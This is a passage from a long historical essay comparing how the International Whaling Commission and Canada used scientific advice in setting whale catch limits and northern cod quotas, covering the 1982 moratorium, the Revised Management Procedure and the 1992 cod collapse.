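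Suppose a stock once numbered 100,000 whales and its maximum sustainable yield is 2,000 a year. Under the new rule, the annual catch limit is 1,800 when 60,000 whales are left, 900 at 57,000 and zero at 54,000. The commission had made most of its earlier cuts only after the fleets failed to catch as many whales as the limits allowed, but the new rule required whaling to stop while there were still plenty to catch.

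For several years the commission largely kept to this rule. The limit for southern fin whales fell from 1,450 in 1973 to 1,000, then 220, and then zero in 1976. By 1979 every southern stock of fin, sei, blue, humpback and right whales was a protection stock, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1979). That year the commission set the limit for southern minke whales at 8,102, the sum of the scientists' figures.

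The whaling countries also had a good self-interested reason to defend scientific advice, because the alternative was now a moratorium. Japan's delegates had resisted the outside scientists' advice in the early 1960s, but in 1982 Japan told the commission that scientific arguments were the only way the whaling nations could protect their legitimate interests.

### Weaknesses in the new procedure

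To apply the rule properly, scientists needed to know a stock's original size, present size and maximum yield, but for many stocks they had no good estimate of any of these. Holt's *Dealing in whales* describes the commission's fallback for minke whales in the northeast Atlantic, where Norway hunted. If past catches and whaling effort showed no trend in the number of whales, the commission provisionally treated the stock as a sustained management stock and set the limit at the average of past catches. For this stock the limit was 1,790, so Norway's whalers could go on catching about as many as before. The Scientific Committee re-examined the evidence in 1982, and by 1984 the limit was down to 635, according to Holt.

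The Bryde's whales off Peru were a worse case. In 1982 most members of the Scientific Committee concluded that errors in Peru's data had led them to overestimate the stock by two to six times, and that only about 1,000 whales were left. The commission could therefore follow its scientists' advice closely and still allow too much whaling. In the same years, Canada was following scientific advice on cod and still allowing too much fishing.

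### What the scientists advised in 1982

In 1979, the commission for the first time restricted whaling more than its scientists had advised. An American proposal to end all commercial whaling won a preliminary vote, but the full meeting narrowed it to a ban on factory ships hunting any whales except minkes. According to the Canadian delegation's report for Fisheries and Oceans Canada, the Scientific Committee had given no clear recommendation before either vote.

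At Brighton in July 1982, the commission adopted a proposal from the Seychelles to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 Antarctic season and the 1986 coastal season. It passed by 25 votes to seven, with five abstentions. Norway and Japan protested that the Scientific Committee had not recommended this. The House committee's staff, who strongly favoured the ban, recorded no such recommendation in their detailed account of the meeting.

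The Scientific Committee gave advice for the coming year, stock by stock. The delegates first voted on it in the Technical Committee, where a simple majority was enough, and then in the full meeting, where a catch limit needed three-quarters of the votes. The House hearing contains the figures for these stocks.

| Stock | Scientific advice | Technical Committee's vote | Limit adopted for 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
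| Minke, northeast Atlantic | 1,690 | 1,521 | None; Norway promised to keep to 1,690 |
| Minke, central North Atlantic | 320 | 288 | 300 |
| Minke, Sea of Japan | 940 | 654 | 940 |
| Fin, East Greenland and Iceland | 118, 167 or 225 | 73 | 167 |
| Fin, Spain, Portugal and British Isles | 78–103 | 0 | 120 |
| Sei, Iceland and Denmark Strait | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bryde's, Peru | 0 (majority) or 340 (minority) | 0 | 165 |
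| Bryde's, East China Sea | 0 or 19 | 0 | 10 |

Most of the final limits were close to the scientific advice, but the delegates reached them by bargaining. The countries that opposed whaling had first voted for very low limits. After winning the ban, they abstained to keep the whaling countries in the commission, and those countries raised the limits again. Two of these limits exceeded the advice. Most of the scientists wanted no hunting of Peru's Bryde's whales, but the commission allowed 165. It also allowed Spain up to 120 fin whales in a single year, although a three-year ceiling of 270 kept the average within the advised range. The scientists could not agree on a figure for sperm whales in the western North Pacific, and the commission gave Japan 850 over two years.

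The ban did not quite override scientific advice, because the scientists had advised on limits for 1983 but not for 1986, so the commission had no figure to reject. The ban's supporters also had a scientific argument. According to the staff report, whaling countries had withheld data, and the New Management Procedure left too little margin for error. In the text that the Marine Mammal Commission reprints, the whaling commission promised to review the ban on the best scientific advice and to assess the stocks by 1990. But uncertainty justified a ban better for some stocks than for others. The Seychelles delegate, who proposed the ban, said that the southern minke whales were clearly in no danger of extinction.

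The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* lists scientific uncertainty and differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling among the reasons for the moratorium. The differing attitudes had become decisive because the membership had changed. The commission had about 20 members through most of the 1970s, and 18 more countries joined between 1980 and 1982, most of them opposed to whaling. The member list in the annual report of the International Whaling Commission (1999) shows that Antigua and Barbuda joined on 21 July 1982, two days before the vote. At least ten of the 25 votes in favour came from countries that had joined since the start of 1980. Without those ten, the result would have been 15 to 7, or 68%, short of the three-quarters needed.

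The three-quarters rule, which had helped the whaling countries block cuts in the 1950s and 1960s, then protected the ban. After 1982, setting a catch limit above zero for any stock required a three-quarters majority, which the whaling countries could not get.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union used their right to object. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan withdrew its objection in stages between May 1987 and April 1988, according to a note to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. The United States could apply strong pressure. Under American law, a country that undermined the commission's decisions would lose at least half of its fishing allocation in American waters, and the president could also embargo its fish.

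### The Revised Management Procedure

The Scientific Committee spent much of the following decade on the promised assessment and on a better rule for setting limits. By the early 1990s it had developed the Revised Management Procedure, a formula that calculates a catch limit from past catches and estimates of current numbers from surveys at sea. The less certain the estimates are, the lower the limit. Without a usable estimate of the stock, the limit is zero.

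The scientists tested the formula on computer-simulated whale populations, which the commission had never done with the 1975 rule. Gambell gives three aims for these tests: catches should not push a stock below a chosen level, limits should not change sharply from year to year, and the long-term catch should be as high as the first two aims permit. The formula allows no catch from a stock below 54% of its original size and lets stocks grow back to more than 70%. Fisheries managers later adopted similar procedures.

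All the committee's members backed the result, a considerable achievement given that they included delegates from both whaling and anti-whaling governments. Donovan and Hammond explain in *Scientific Committee Handbook* that governments choose the national delegations and that the committee does not settle scientific questions by voting. Hammond, a British expert on whale and seal populations, chaired the committee in 1992 and 1993.

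In May 1993 the commission met in Kyoto and declined to adopt the procedure, a formula that might allow some whaling. Hammond resigned as chairman over the decision but stayed on the committee. The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* quotes his letter to Gambell, in which he asked why the commission kept scientific advisers if it treated their united advice on a major question "with contempt". He told the newspaper that the commission's reasons had nothing to do with science. Ruud had left the same post in 1965 because the commission allowed too much whaling.

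The refusal to adopt the procedure was a much clearer rejection of scientific advice than the vote of 1982. The commission had asked for a procedure, and its scientists had recommended one without dissent. Hammond also pointed out that adopting it would not have ended the moratorium, since the commission would still have had to debate humane killing and the inspection of whaling ships. Doubts about those matters were therefore a weak reason to refuse the procedure, though they were a reason to keep the moratorium.

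The commission accepted the procedure a year later, at the meeting that also created a whale sanctuary in the Southern Ocean. The animal-protection newspaper Animal People warned in *Whales for missiles* (1994) that the moratorium might end in less than a year. But the commission would not use the procedure until its members agreed on a system of inspection and observation. It set up working groups on costs, catch verification and compliance, and in 2007 it recognised that the talks had reached an impasse.

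### The case for keeping the ban

Peter Taylor, an environmental scientist, replied to Hammond within days. His *Politics and science in the whaling debate* argued that adopting the procedure would be as political as refusing it. Taylor wrote that scientists outside the committee could hardly follow the formula and that many commissioners did not share its developers' confidence in it. The formula also treated each species separately, although whales live in a wider web of species. The difficulty of following the formula called for a clearer explanation or an outside review, but it was not evidence that the formula would fail. Some caution about the data was reasonable, however. The British government told Parliament that members at the 1994 meeting had questioned a Norwegian estimate of minke whale numbers in the northeast Atlantic, which the Scientific Committee had endorsed as the best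 available (Hansard, 1995).

Enforcement was a stronger argument, because a formula for safe catches can't stop whalers from exceeding them. The House hearing reprints an article by campaigners about South Korea, which reported catching fin whales but no Bryde's whales between 1965 and 1975. When fin whales became a protected stock in 1976, Korea reported catching no fin whales and 43 Bryde's whales. These yielded about 15 tonnes of meat each, in line with Korea's earlier fin whales and more than twice the 6.5 tonnes expected from a Bryde's whale. The campaigners had an obvious interest, but the figures came from Korea's own fishery statistics. The Soviet Union's false catch reports were a far larger example.

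Many governments also objected to whaling itself. In 1982 Antigua and Barbuda called the humane question more important than "the numbers game". In 1998 Japan asked for a catch of 50 minke whales for its coastal villages, 0.2% of a stock it put at 25,000. The commission refused by 17 votes to 12, with four abstentions. Some opponents cited the sale of whale meat of unknown origin in Japan and gaps in knowledge of the stock, but New Zealand said it opposed any return to commercial whaling at any time.

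No estimate of whale numbers can resolve an objection to whaling on principle. Such an objection fits awkwardly with the 1946 convention, though, and Switzerland abstained in 1982 partly because it thought the ban failed the convention's scientific requirement. Gambell took a more flexible view, saying in an interview reprinted in the House hearing that members could interpret the convention to suit current attitudes to whales. Even on that view, a government that opposed whaling on principle could have accepted the formula and still voted for zero catches.

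### Who won after 1982

The history of the ban shows that harvesting interests can lose. The whaling countries lost in 1982 and have never regained a three-quarters majority. But their industry was already small by then, because whalers had destroyed the most valuable stocks and most of the old whaling nations had given up whaling. The commission's later record therefore gives little reason to expect that an industry that is still large and profitable would lose in the same way.

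*Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019), a chapter in a book edited by Peterson, argues that environmentalists "hijacked" the commission and that a battle over values pushed science aside. "Hijacked" is a loaded word for countries that joined under rules open to every government, but the rest of the judgement fits the events of 1993 and 2010. In 2010 the commission's leaders tried to bring the whaling countries back under control with ten years of negotiated catch limits. Hood (2010) reported in *Proposed kill quotas for whales too high* that members of the Scientific Committee had calculated that the proposed limits were about double the tolerable level for North Atlantic fin whales and eastern North Atlantic minke whales. The limit for central North Atlantic minke whales was well within the safe level. Following the scientists this time would have meant less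 whaling than the proposed compromise. The commission's members failed to agree on the plan.

Some countries kept whaling despite the commission's ban on commercial whaling. Norway hunts under its 1982 objection to the ban and took 503 minke whales in 1997. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation about the ban, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan hunted under permits for scientific research, which the convention allows, until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme killed more whales than its research aims could justify. Japan left the commission in 2019 and now whales commercially.

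IISD's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024) reports that voting had changed little by the September 2024 meeting in Lima. The ban stayed in place, a proposed South Atlantic sanctuary narrowly failed, and supporters of whaling withdrew a resolution on developing the industry. The Scientific Committee reported cuts of 30% to its research budget and 62% to its meeting budget. Antigua and Barbuda complained that the scientists were drifting from their task of advising on stocks and catch limits.

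The next meeting opened in Hobart, Australia, on 28 September 2026. The sanctuary again fell short of the required majority, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Walschutzgebiet im Südatlantik scheitert erneut an Blockade* (2026). Antigua and Barbuda, which had joined just in time to vote for the ban in 1982, proposed a draft resolution to clear the way for commercial whaling to resume. The commission dropped it on the last day, according to Kessler's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

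## Northern cod advice, quotas and collapse, 1977 to 1992

Canada took charge of the northern cod in 1977, soon after the whaling commission began to set limits stock by stock. The stock collapsed within 15 years, even though Canada was in a much stronger position than the commission. A single government set the catch limit, employed the scientists who studied the cod, and could cut the limit without winning a vote.

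Until 1988 the scientists advised catches that were far too high, and ministers broadly accepted this advice. In January 1989 the scientists cut their recommended catch by more than half, but ministers then allowed much larger catches than Canada's own target permitted.

### Foreign fleets and the 200-mile limit

In the century before 1950, fleets caught about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year and the stock showed no obvious sign of decline, according to Harris (1990) in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*. Most Newfoundland fishers worked inshore, where the cod came to feed in summer. In the late 1950s European trawlers began fishing much farther out, on the dense shoals that gathered to spawn. The total catch reached about 810,000 tonnes in 1968. Twelve foreign countries, led by Portugal, Spain and the Soviet Union, took about 687,000 tonnes of it, according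 to the DFO scientists Baird, Bishop and Murphy in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, their account of the cod assessments. The inshore catch fell from about 160,000 tonnes in 1959 to 35,000 in 1974.

An international fisheries commission introduced total allowable catches (TACs) for the stock in 1973, but they were too high to restrain fishing. In 1974 the TAC was 657,000 tonnes and the fleets caught about 372,000, according to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a briefing paper for Canada's Parliament. Fishing mortality in those years approached 1.0, a rate that removes about 63% of the fishable stock in a year. In 1975 the commission's scientists recommended the much lower F0.1 target.

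On 1 January 1977 Canada claimed control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and it reduced the foreign fleets' shares. At first it aimed for a fishing rate of 0.16, below the F0.1 rate of 0.20, so that the spawning stock could grow to between 1.2 and 1.8 million tonnes. In 1983 the scientists thought the stock had reached that range, and they based their advice for 1984 on F0.1. They had badly overestimated it. *Assessment of the cod stock in NAFO Divisions 2J and 3KL* (Baird and Bishop 1989) later put the weight of all cod aged three and over at about 1.2 million tonnes in 1984, and most of those fish were too young to spawn.

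The total allowable catch rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984, and people expected it to go much higher. In 1982 a federal task force under Michael Kirby forecast a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987. Companies borrowed heavily to buy boats and build processing plants. The federal government licensed the fishers and the province licensed the plants. A later review panel warned that every licence holder expected enough fish to live on.

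### From the laboratory to the minister

DFO's scientists presented their analyses as working papers to a CAFSAC subcommittee of other DFO scientists. The subcommittee summarised the state of the stock for a steering committee, which wrote the official advice. That advice went to the Atlantic Groundfish Advisory Committee, where representatives of fishing companies and fishers sat with federal and provincial officials. This committee made recommendations to DFO's managers, and the minister made the final decision.

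For northern cod, this arrangement was complete only from 1987. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) took over from the earlier international commission in 1979 and was formally responsible for assessing the stock until 1986. DFO scientists were already closely involved, and Baird and Bishop wrote the 1986 assessment.

The scientific advice lost detail before it reached decision-makers. Hutchings and colleagues found that the assessment documents often gave only one picture of a stock, with little or no indication of how uncertain it was. The scientists also did not assess the options that managers and industry had in mind, because DFO regarded policy as the minister's business. Industry, however, could comment on the science before it was final. According to CAFSAC's *Advice on the Management of Groundfish Stocks* (1990), the scientists took their draft results to two meetings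 of the advisory committee in 1990 to consult industry. They then held several more meetings with industry about northern cod and other stocks. Companies therefore had a chance to challenge the scientists' work that few outside researchers had, though this does not prove that industry changed any figure.

Glenn Blackwood, a biologist who attended many of the federal and provincial meetings for the Newfoundland government, described them in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans' *Evidence* (2005). He recalled that the members spent very little time on the state of the stock and most of their time on how to get a bigger share. He said scientists with good news got more respect than scientists with bad news. He was speaking some 15 years after the events and accepted part of the blame himself.

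The minister was not obliged to accept the scientists' figure. *Unnatural Disaster* (Brubaker 2000), which argues for giving fishers permanent private rights to the stocks, quotes a 1976 federal policy under which catches would depend on "economic and social requirements" rather than on what a stock could yield. Canada had also committed itself to fishing at the F0.1 rate. A minister who put jobs first was therefore following the 1976 policy but breaking the F0.1 commitment.

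### The dispute of 1986

The inshore catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, although the official assessments showed a growing stock. Inshore fishers blamed the offshore trawlers, which were now mostly Canadian. Officials attributed the poor catches of 1985 to cold water. In October 1986, participants at a meeting at DFO's Newfoundland office discussed the discrepancy between the catches and the assessments and listed questions for CAFSAC, which took them up on 14 November.

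George Winters, the head of one of the office's research divisions, wrote a short paper for the November meeting with a rude title in mock Latin. It criticised how NAFO's scientists had estimated the stock. They had two indicators of its size, the hauls of research vessels and the catch rates of commercial trawlers, which gave widely different estimates. The scientists had assumed that the true size was between the two. Winters pointed out that both indicators might be wrong in the same direction. If only one was wrong, he argued, the scientists should have worked out the size of its error or discarded it.

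Winters concluded that the scientists had overestimated the stock since 1977 because they relied too heavily on the trawlers' catch rates. He also found that inshore catches were lower when the offshore fleet was taking a larger share of the stock, which supported the inshore fishers. He attributed the poor inshore seasons to overfishing caused by "persistently inappropriate advice on TAC levels".

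CAFSAC's answers were hard to reconcile. When asked how large the stock was, it admitted that the two signs conflicted, but said the conflict was no worse than for other cod stocks and repeated the official estimate of how much the stock had grown since 1977. When asked about past catches, however, it conceded Winters's main point and found that the fishing rate had been about twice the target.

Outside scientists were reaching the same view. The Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association commissioned biologists at Memorial University in St. John's to review DFO's assessments, in what became known as the Keats report. They calculated that fishing had removed 30 to 50% of the fishable stock each year since 1977, when the target was about 20%, according to *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science in the Northern Cod Stock Collapse*, a master's report from the same university.

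DFO dismissed the Keats report, written in four weeks for a group with an obvious interest in the result, as superficial and biased. A later chairman of CAFSAC's steering committee called the analysis "somewhat naive" and said it had been easy to discount. Those were reasons to check the work carefully, but CAFSAC had reached the same conclusion from the same data at about the same time, and DFO did not say so publicly.

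That autumn's research survey caught far more cod than the 1985 survey. This brought the survey estimates into line with the trawlers' catch rates and seemed to resolve the discrepancy between them. Hutchings and colleagues point out that the stock could not have grown so much in one year. According to Baird and colleagues, DFO's scientists used the 1986 figure anyway because they suspected that the surveys in 1984 and 1985 had missed many cod, which made the jump look less implausible. The water near the seabed had been unusually cold in those two years, and the surveys had also found fewer flatfish, even though boats were hardly catching any. This was a reasonable argument for doubting the earlier surveys, but it did not show that the 1986 survey was reliable.

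The 1987 assessment put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes and the fishing rate at 0.21, almost exactly on target. On these figures, the fleets could have caught more than the TAC allowed. By 1990 the scientists thought the 1986 stock had been only about 60% of the size indicated by the 1987 assessment.

Public criticism continued, and in 1987 the fisheries minister, Tom Siddon, appointed an independent group under the fisheries scientist D. L. Alverson. The master's report describes the group's findings as much the same as those of the Keats report, but Emery reports that its estimate of the stock, like CAFSAC's that year, was about 50% larger than the one scientists reached in 1989. According to Hutchings and colleagues, the group also found that the data were consistent with fishing rates that differed by a factor of two, which may be why both sides could find support in its work. The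 review did not lead to a lower TAC, which went from 256,000 tonnes in 1987 back up to 266,000 in 1988.

### The advice falls in 1989

In the autumn of 1988 the scientists began using a more rigorous method called ADAPT. It uses the number of fish of each age in past catches to work out how many must have been alive. It then finds the present stock size that best matches the survey results or catch rates. With two more years of data, the scientists could also see that the 1986 survey was an outlier.

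Baird and Bishop ran the method separately on the two kinds of data. The surveys gave a fishing mortality of 0.57 for 1988 and a stock that had been shrinking since 1985. The trawlers' catch rates gave 0.30 and a growing stock. Baird and Bishop averaged the results to get 0.436 and calculated from that figure that a catch of 125,000 tonnes in 1989 would meet the F0.1 target.

Winters had objected to this kind of compromise in 1986. A year after its advice for 1989, CAFSAC acknowledged that the surveys had fitted the model much better than the catch rates had. It gave the surveys most of the weight and lowered its estimate of the 1989 stock from about a million tonnes to 800,000. The F0.1 catch for 1989 was therefore probably lower than the 125,000 tonnes that had shocked the industry.

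On 8 February 1989 Siddon announced a provisional TAC of 235,000 tonnes. It would allow more fishing than F0.1, but the aim was to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". Baird and colleagues confirm that, on the scientists' January estimates, a catch of that size would have left the stock about as large at the start of 1990 as it had been a year before.

Siddon had in effect chosen the sustainable yield instead of the F0.1 catch. This was the clearest override in the cod record, since the limit was 110,000 tonnes, or 88%, above the scientists' figure. It was also risky, because a catch set at the sustainable yield will shrink the stock if the estimate behind it is too high, and the official estimates for northern cod had been too high for more than a decade. A catch at the F0.1 rate would have left some room for error.

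The long run of overestimates also made the cut harder to accept. Fishers and plant owners had heard for years that the stock was growing, and then in a single winter the recommended catch fell from 266,000 tonnes to 125,000. Blackwood told the parliamentary committee that the province found it very difficult to adjust to such a "flip-flop".

### The Harris panel and the 1990 limit

Four days after announcing the TAC, the government set up a seven-member panel to find out why the advice had changed so much. Leslie Harris, a historian and the president of Memorial University, led it. Its members included Alverson and John Pope, another expert on stock assessment. The panel delivered its final report in February 1990.

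The panel confirmed that fishing had been at least double the target rate since 1977. The stock had grown until 1984 only because unusually many young fish had joined it, and now few were joining. Harris criticises the scientists for being too sure of themselves and for ignoring the inshore fishers' doubts, but stresses how hard it is to count fish over such a large area with only a few years of data.

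The panel put current fishing mortality at 0.45 or higher, which means fishing was removing at least 36% of the fishable stock a year. It urged the government to cut the rate immediately to 0.30 at most, or about 26% a year, and to reach 0.20 as soon as it could. The panel warned that any recovery would probably be very slow even at 0.30. But it also wrote that there was no immediate threat to the stock's survival, which made it easier for a minister to delay the cut.

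By then the TAC for 1990 stood at 199,262 tonnes. Emery gives no tonnage from the scientists for that year, so the panel's recommended fishing mortality rate of 0.30 is the best available standard for judging it. In 1990 CAFSAC estimated that recent fishing mortality was slightly above 0.50, so reaching 0.30 would have required a very large cut in the catch.

Bernard Valcourt, Siddon's successor, released the report on 30 March 1990 and refused to cut that year's TAC further because of the hardship it would cause. The government argued that it had already lowered the limit by 25% since 1988. It said future limits would depend on scientific assessments and talks with industry, and would take account of the social and economic effects.

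Officially, the government accepted nearly all of the panel's 29 recommendations. The Implementation Task Force on Northern Cod (1990), which planned how to carry them out, counted only two as rejected. Emery counts three, including the cut for 1990. The government had accepted the aim of fishing less but had put off the part that would have eliminated jobs that year. In May it announced a five-year, $584 million programme to help the industry adjust and to rebuild the stocks.

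### How the 1991 limit became 190,000 tonnes

CAFSAC's advice for 1991 contained a table of catches that it described as "considered biologically acceptable".

| Option for 1991 | Fishing mortality | Catch (tonnes) | Expected growth of the stock in 1991 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the F0.1 target | 0.20 | 100,000 | 115,000 |
| Go halfway to the target | 0.33 | 150,000 | 65,000 |
| Fish at double the target rate | 0.40 | 170,000 | 45,000 |
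| Take the whole natural increase | Not given | 215,000 | 0 |

The halfway option followed what officials called the 50% rule, which set the next limit midway between the current TAC and the F0.1 catch. With a current TAC of about 200,000 tonnes and an F0.1 catch of 100,000, the rule gave a limit of 150,000.

CAFSAC saw no need to cut fishing to the F0.1 target rate at once, so it did not recommend the F0.1 catch. It expected the spawning stock to fall in 1990 and 1991 even at that rate, because very few of the cod born in 1983 and 1984 had survived. But it believed that the cod born in 1986 were about 50% more numerous than average and would greatly increase the spawning stock when they matured in 1993. It warned that all the options depended largely on these fish, whose numbers it would know more accurately only after they had spent a few more years in the fishery.

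Like DFO, the American ocean research programme U.S. GLOBEC was optimistic. Its summary *Northern Cod* forecast that the stock would grow if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes.

With the target catch set aside, the advisory committee debated catch limits of 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000 tonnes, the last almost the same as the existing limit. According to Hutchings and colleagues, its members had little information about the risks of each option or how likely the stock was to grow under it. The minister then chose 190,000 tonnes.

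The minister's 190,000 tonnes was nearly double the F0.1 catch, but it was within the range that CAFSAC's scientists had called acceptable, and on their figures the stock would still have grown by about 25,000 tonnes. It looks like a plain override in Hutchings and colleagues' account because they list CAFSAC's options only up to 170,000 tonnes, whereas CAFSAC's own table includes 215,000. The minister can fairly be blamed for choosing a catch near the top of the range when the scientists had been wrong so often. But the scientists had offered that range only months after the Harris panel called for an urgent reduction in fishing.

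The fleets could not catch the 190,000 tonnes allowed for 1991, and the official total was 150,000. The inshore catch fell to 60,000 tonnes from 113,000 the year before, about half of what inshore boats were allowed. As in the Antarctic in 1962/63, the limit no longer restrained the catch. In December 1991 the government nevertheless set a TAC of 185,000 tonnes for 1992.

### European catches outside the limit

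On average over the year, about 3 to 5% of the stock lay beyond Canada's 200-mile zone, on the "Nose" of the Grand Bank. NAFO was responsible for fishing there and banned catching northern cod from 1986. Like the whaling commission, it allowed members to escape a decision by objecting to it. The European Community used this right to set its own quotas.

The Community argued that it was entitled to fish in international waters, that its boats had fished there for centuries, and that a ban made no sense while Canada was fishing the same stock inside its own zone. The last argument had some merit, because Canada was fishing heavily. But it supported a claim to a share of the TAC, not to the catches the European boats were taking on top of it.

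In 1986 foreign fleets took 61,000 tonnes, most of it caught by Spanish and Portuguese boats on the Nose. The foreign catch was about 20,000 tonnes in 1988. For 1991 Canadian authorities estimated from logbooks and patrols that foreign boats had taken 48,900 tonnes, 41,900 of them by Community vessels. Portugal, Spain and Germany reported only about 24,500 tonnes between them. The true catch may have been somewhere in between, since Canada had an interest in a high estimate and the Europeans in a low one.

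Foreign fishing made the decline worse, especially in 1991, when it accounted for more than a quarter of the catch by Canada's estimate, but it can't explain the collapse by itself. Canadian boats took about 242,000 tonnes in 1988. In 1991 they took about 120,000 tonnes, which by itself was more than the F0.1 catch. The Community agreed to stop fishing northern cod outside the zone only in September 1992, after Canada had closed its own fishery.

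### Advice, limits and catches compared

Emery's paper gives the TACs and total catches below, in thousands of tonnes. The catches from 1989 onwards are provisional.

| Year | Scientists' figure for meeting the target | TAC | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Advice at F0.1, in line with the TAC | 266 | 232 |
| 1985 | As above | 266 | 231 |
| 1986 | As above | 266 | 251 |
| 1987 | As above | 256 | 235 |
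| 1988 | 266 or about 290 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | 125 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | No tonnage; Harris panel urged F of 0.30 at most | 199 | 219 |
| 1991 | 100, but higher catches also acceptable | 190 | 150, or about 171 on Canada's estimate |
| 1992 | 50, advised in June | 185, cut to 120 in February | Fishery closed in July |

Both 1988 figures come from Baird and colleagues, who give 266,000 tonnes in their paper's summary and about 290,000 in its body.

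Baird and Bishop estimated in 1989 that fishing mortality had been about 0.45 since 1982. That rate removes twice the share of the stock that F0.1 does, so about half of each year's catch was above the target. By a rough calculation, the excess came to 120,000 tonnes a year between 1984 and 1988. Ministers were then keeping to the target as the scientists calculated it, so this overfishing came from the scientists' errors. In 1989, Siddon set a limit well above the F0.1 catch, and the fleets exceeded the F0.1 catch by 128,000 tonnes.

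The annual excess was thus about the same before and after the advice changed, and the scientists' errors lasted much longer. But the later overfishing is harder to excuse, because the stock was smaller and the minister had a clear warning by then. Blackwood told Parliament that boats killed 700,000 tonnes of cod between the warning and the closure. The catches in the table suggest slightly less, about 650,000 tonnes including the first months of 1992.

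### The closure of July 1992

Early in 1992 the trawlers found few cod, and many of those were small. By the middle of May Canadian boats had caught about 14,400 tonnes, compared with 41,700 in the same period of 1991. Community vessels on the Nose caught 6,900 tonnes from January to April, down from 21,600, although the number of vessels was about the same.

On 24 February the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, reduced the TAC to 120,000 tonnes, which in practice ended the winter trawler season. But he let the traditional inshore fishery continue without a catch limit. Canada then asked NAFO to call a special meeting of scientists from its member countries to check the Canadian data. They met in early June and found the stock at or near its lowest recorded level. They advised treating 50,000 tonnes as the F0.1 catch for the year and said the cause of the decline was unclear.

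By then, the estimated stock of northern cod aged three and over was 520,000 to 640,000 tonnes. Only 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes of this was fish old enough to spawn, down from about 400,000 tonnes four years earlier and 1.6 million in the early 1960s.

Crosbie closed the fishery on 2 July 1992. The day before, he had shouted at hecklers that he had not taken the fish out of the sea, and the government blamed mainly "ecological factors" in its announcement, according to Brubaker. The NAFO scientists' findings were not definite enough to support that claim, and most later research has attributed the collapse to overfishing.

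About 19,000 fishers and plant workers qualified for emergency payments of between $225 and $406 a week. The losses extended beyond this group, since the fishery had directly or indirectly supported some 31,000 jobs in 1991, nine-tenths of them in Newfoundland and Labrador. Over the next few years, Canada closed or cut back most of its other Atlantic fisheries for cod and similar bottom-dwelling fish. According to Brubaker, all the closures together put 40,000 people out of work.

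The government expected the closure to last two years and planned its payments accordingly. DFO had published a graph in which the spawning stock grew more than sixfold by 1994, to as much as 600,000 tonnes. That would have required the stock to at least double every year. Hutchings and colleagues compared the forecast with estimates in the scientific literature, which implied growth of only 9 to 19% a year. At those rates, a sixfold increase would have taken 10 to 20 years.

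## Later reconstructions of the stocks

The northern cod had still not recovered thirty years after the fishery closed. Since the closure, scientists have applied better models to the old catch data to estimate how many cod there were, how many the fleets removed and how many died of other causes. Whale scientists had to redo much of their work after 1993, when Russian scientists disclosed that the Soviet catch reports were false. These reconstructions help show how wrong the scientific advice was and whether following it would have been enough to protect the stocks.

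### Working backwards from the catch

Scientists rebuild a past stock by adding up its dead, as in the ADAPT method that DFO adopted in 1988. They take all the fish born in one year and start with the number still alive. Then they step back a year at a time, adding the fish that boats caught and an allowance for natural deaths. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, set out the usual formula for northern cod:

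N(this year) = N(next year) × e^m + catch × e^(m/2)

Here N is the number of fish at the start of the year and m is the rate of natural death. Scientists usually assumed that m was 0.2, or about 18% a year. The formula adjusts the catch for half a year of natural death because it treats the whole catch as taken at midyear.

The starting number is the weak point because it is an estimate of fish that nobody has caught yet. In the made-up example below, boats caught 4,000 fish at age five, 6,000 at age six and 5,000 at age seven. One scientist thinks 1,000 are still alive at age eight, and another thinks 5,000.

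| Age | Catch | Stock if 1,000 survive | Stock if 5,000 survive | Second estimate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (now) | None yet | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 5,000 | 6,747 | 11,633 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 14,872 | 20,839 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 22,586 | 29,874 | 1.3 |

The two scientists' estimates of the current stock differ by a factor of five, but their estimates of the stock three years ago differ by only about a third. Estimates of the distant past are therefore fairly reliable if the catch records and the natural death rate are right. The estimate for the current year, which a minister needs to set a limit, is the least certain and rests mainly on surveys and catch rates.

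Later data can substantially lower or raise such an estimate. The 1993 assessment, which Myers and Cadigan used, lowered the June 1992 estimate of northern cod's spawning stock from at least 72,000 tonnes to 22,000 tonnes. In its 2019 *Stock Assessment of NAFO Divs. 2J3KL Cod*, DFO raised its estimate of the 2018 spawning stock from 315,000 to 383,000 tonnes after a single year.

In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (*Science*, 2024), Edgar and colleagues looked for a general bias in estimates of stock size. For 230 fisheries, they compared the size that scientists estimated at the time with the size that later assessments gave for the same year. The original estimates were generally too high for overfished stocks, and the recoveries reported for these stocks were often not real. After allowing for this bias, they calculated that the number of stocks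 that had fallen below a tenth of their highest known size was probably 85% higher than scientists had recognised.

That pattern fits northern cod in the 1980s. But the comparison treats the later assessment as the truth, and a later model can share the earlier one's faults or add new ones. The bias is also not universal. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025), the department's present cod model tends to underestimate the spawning stock.

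### Why catch rates stayed high

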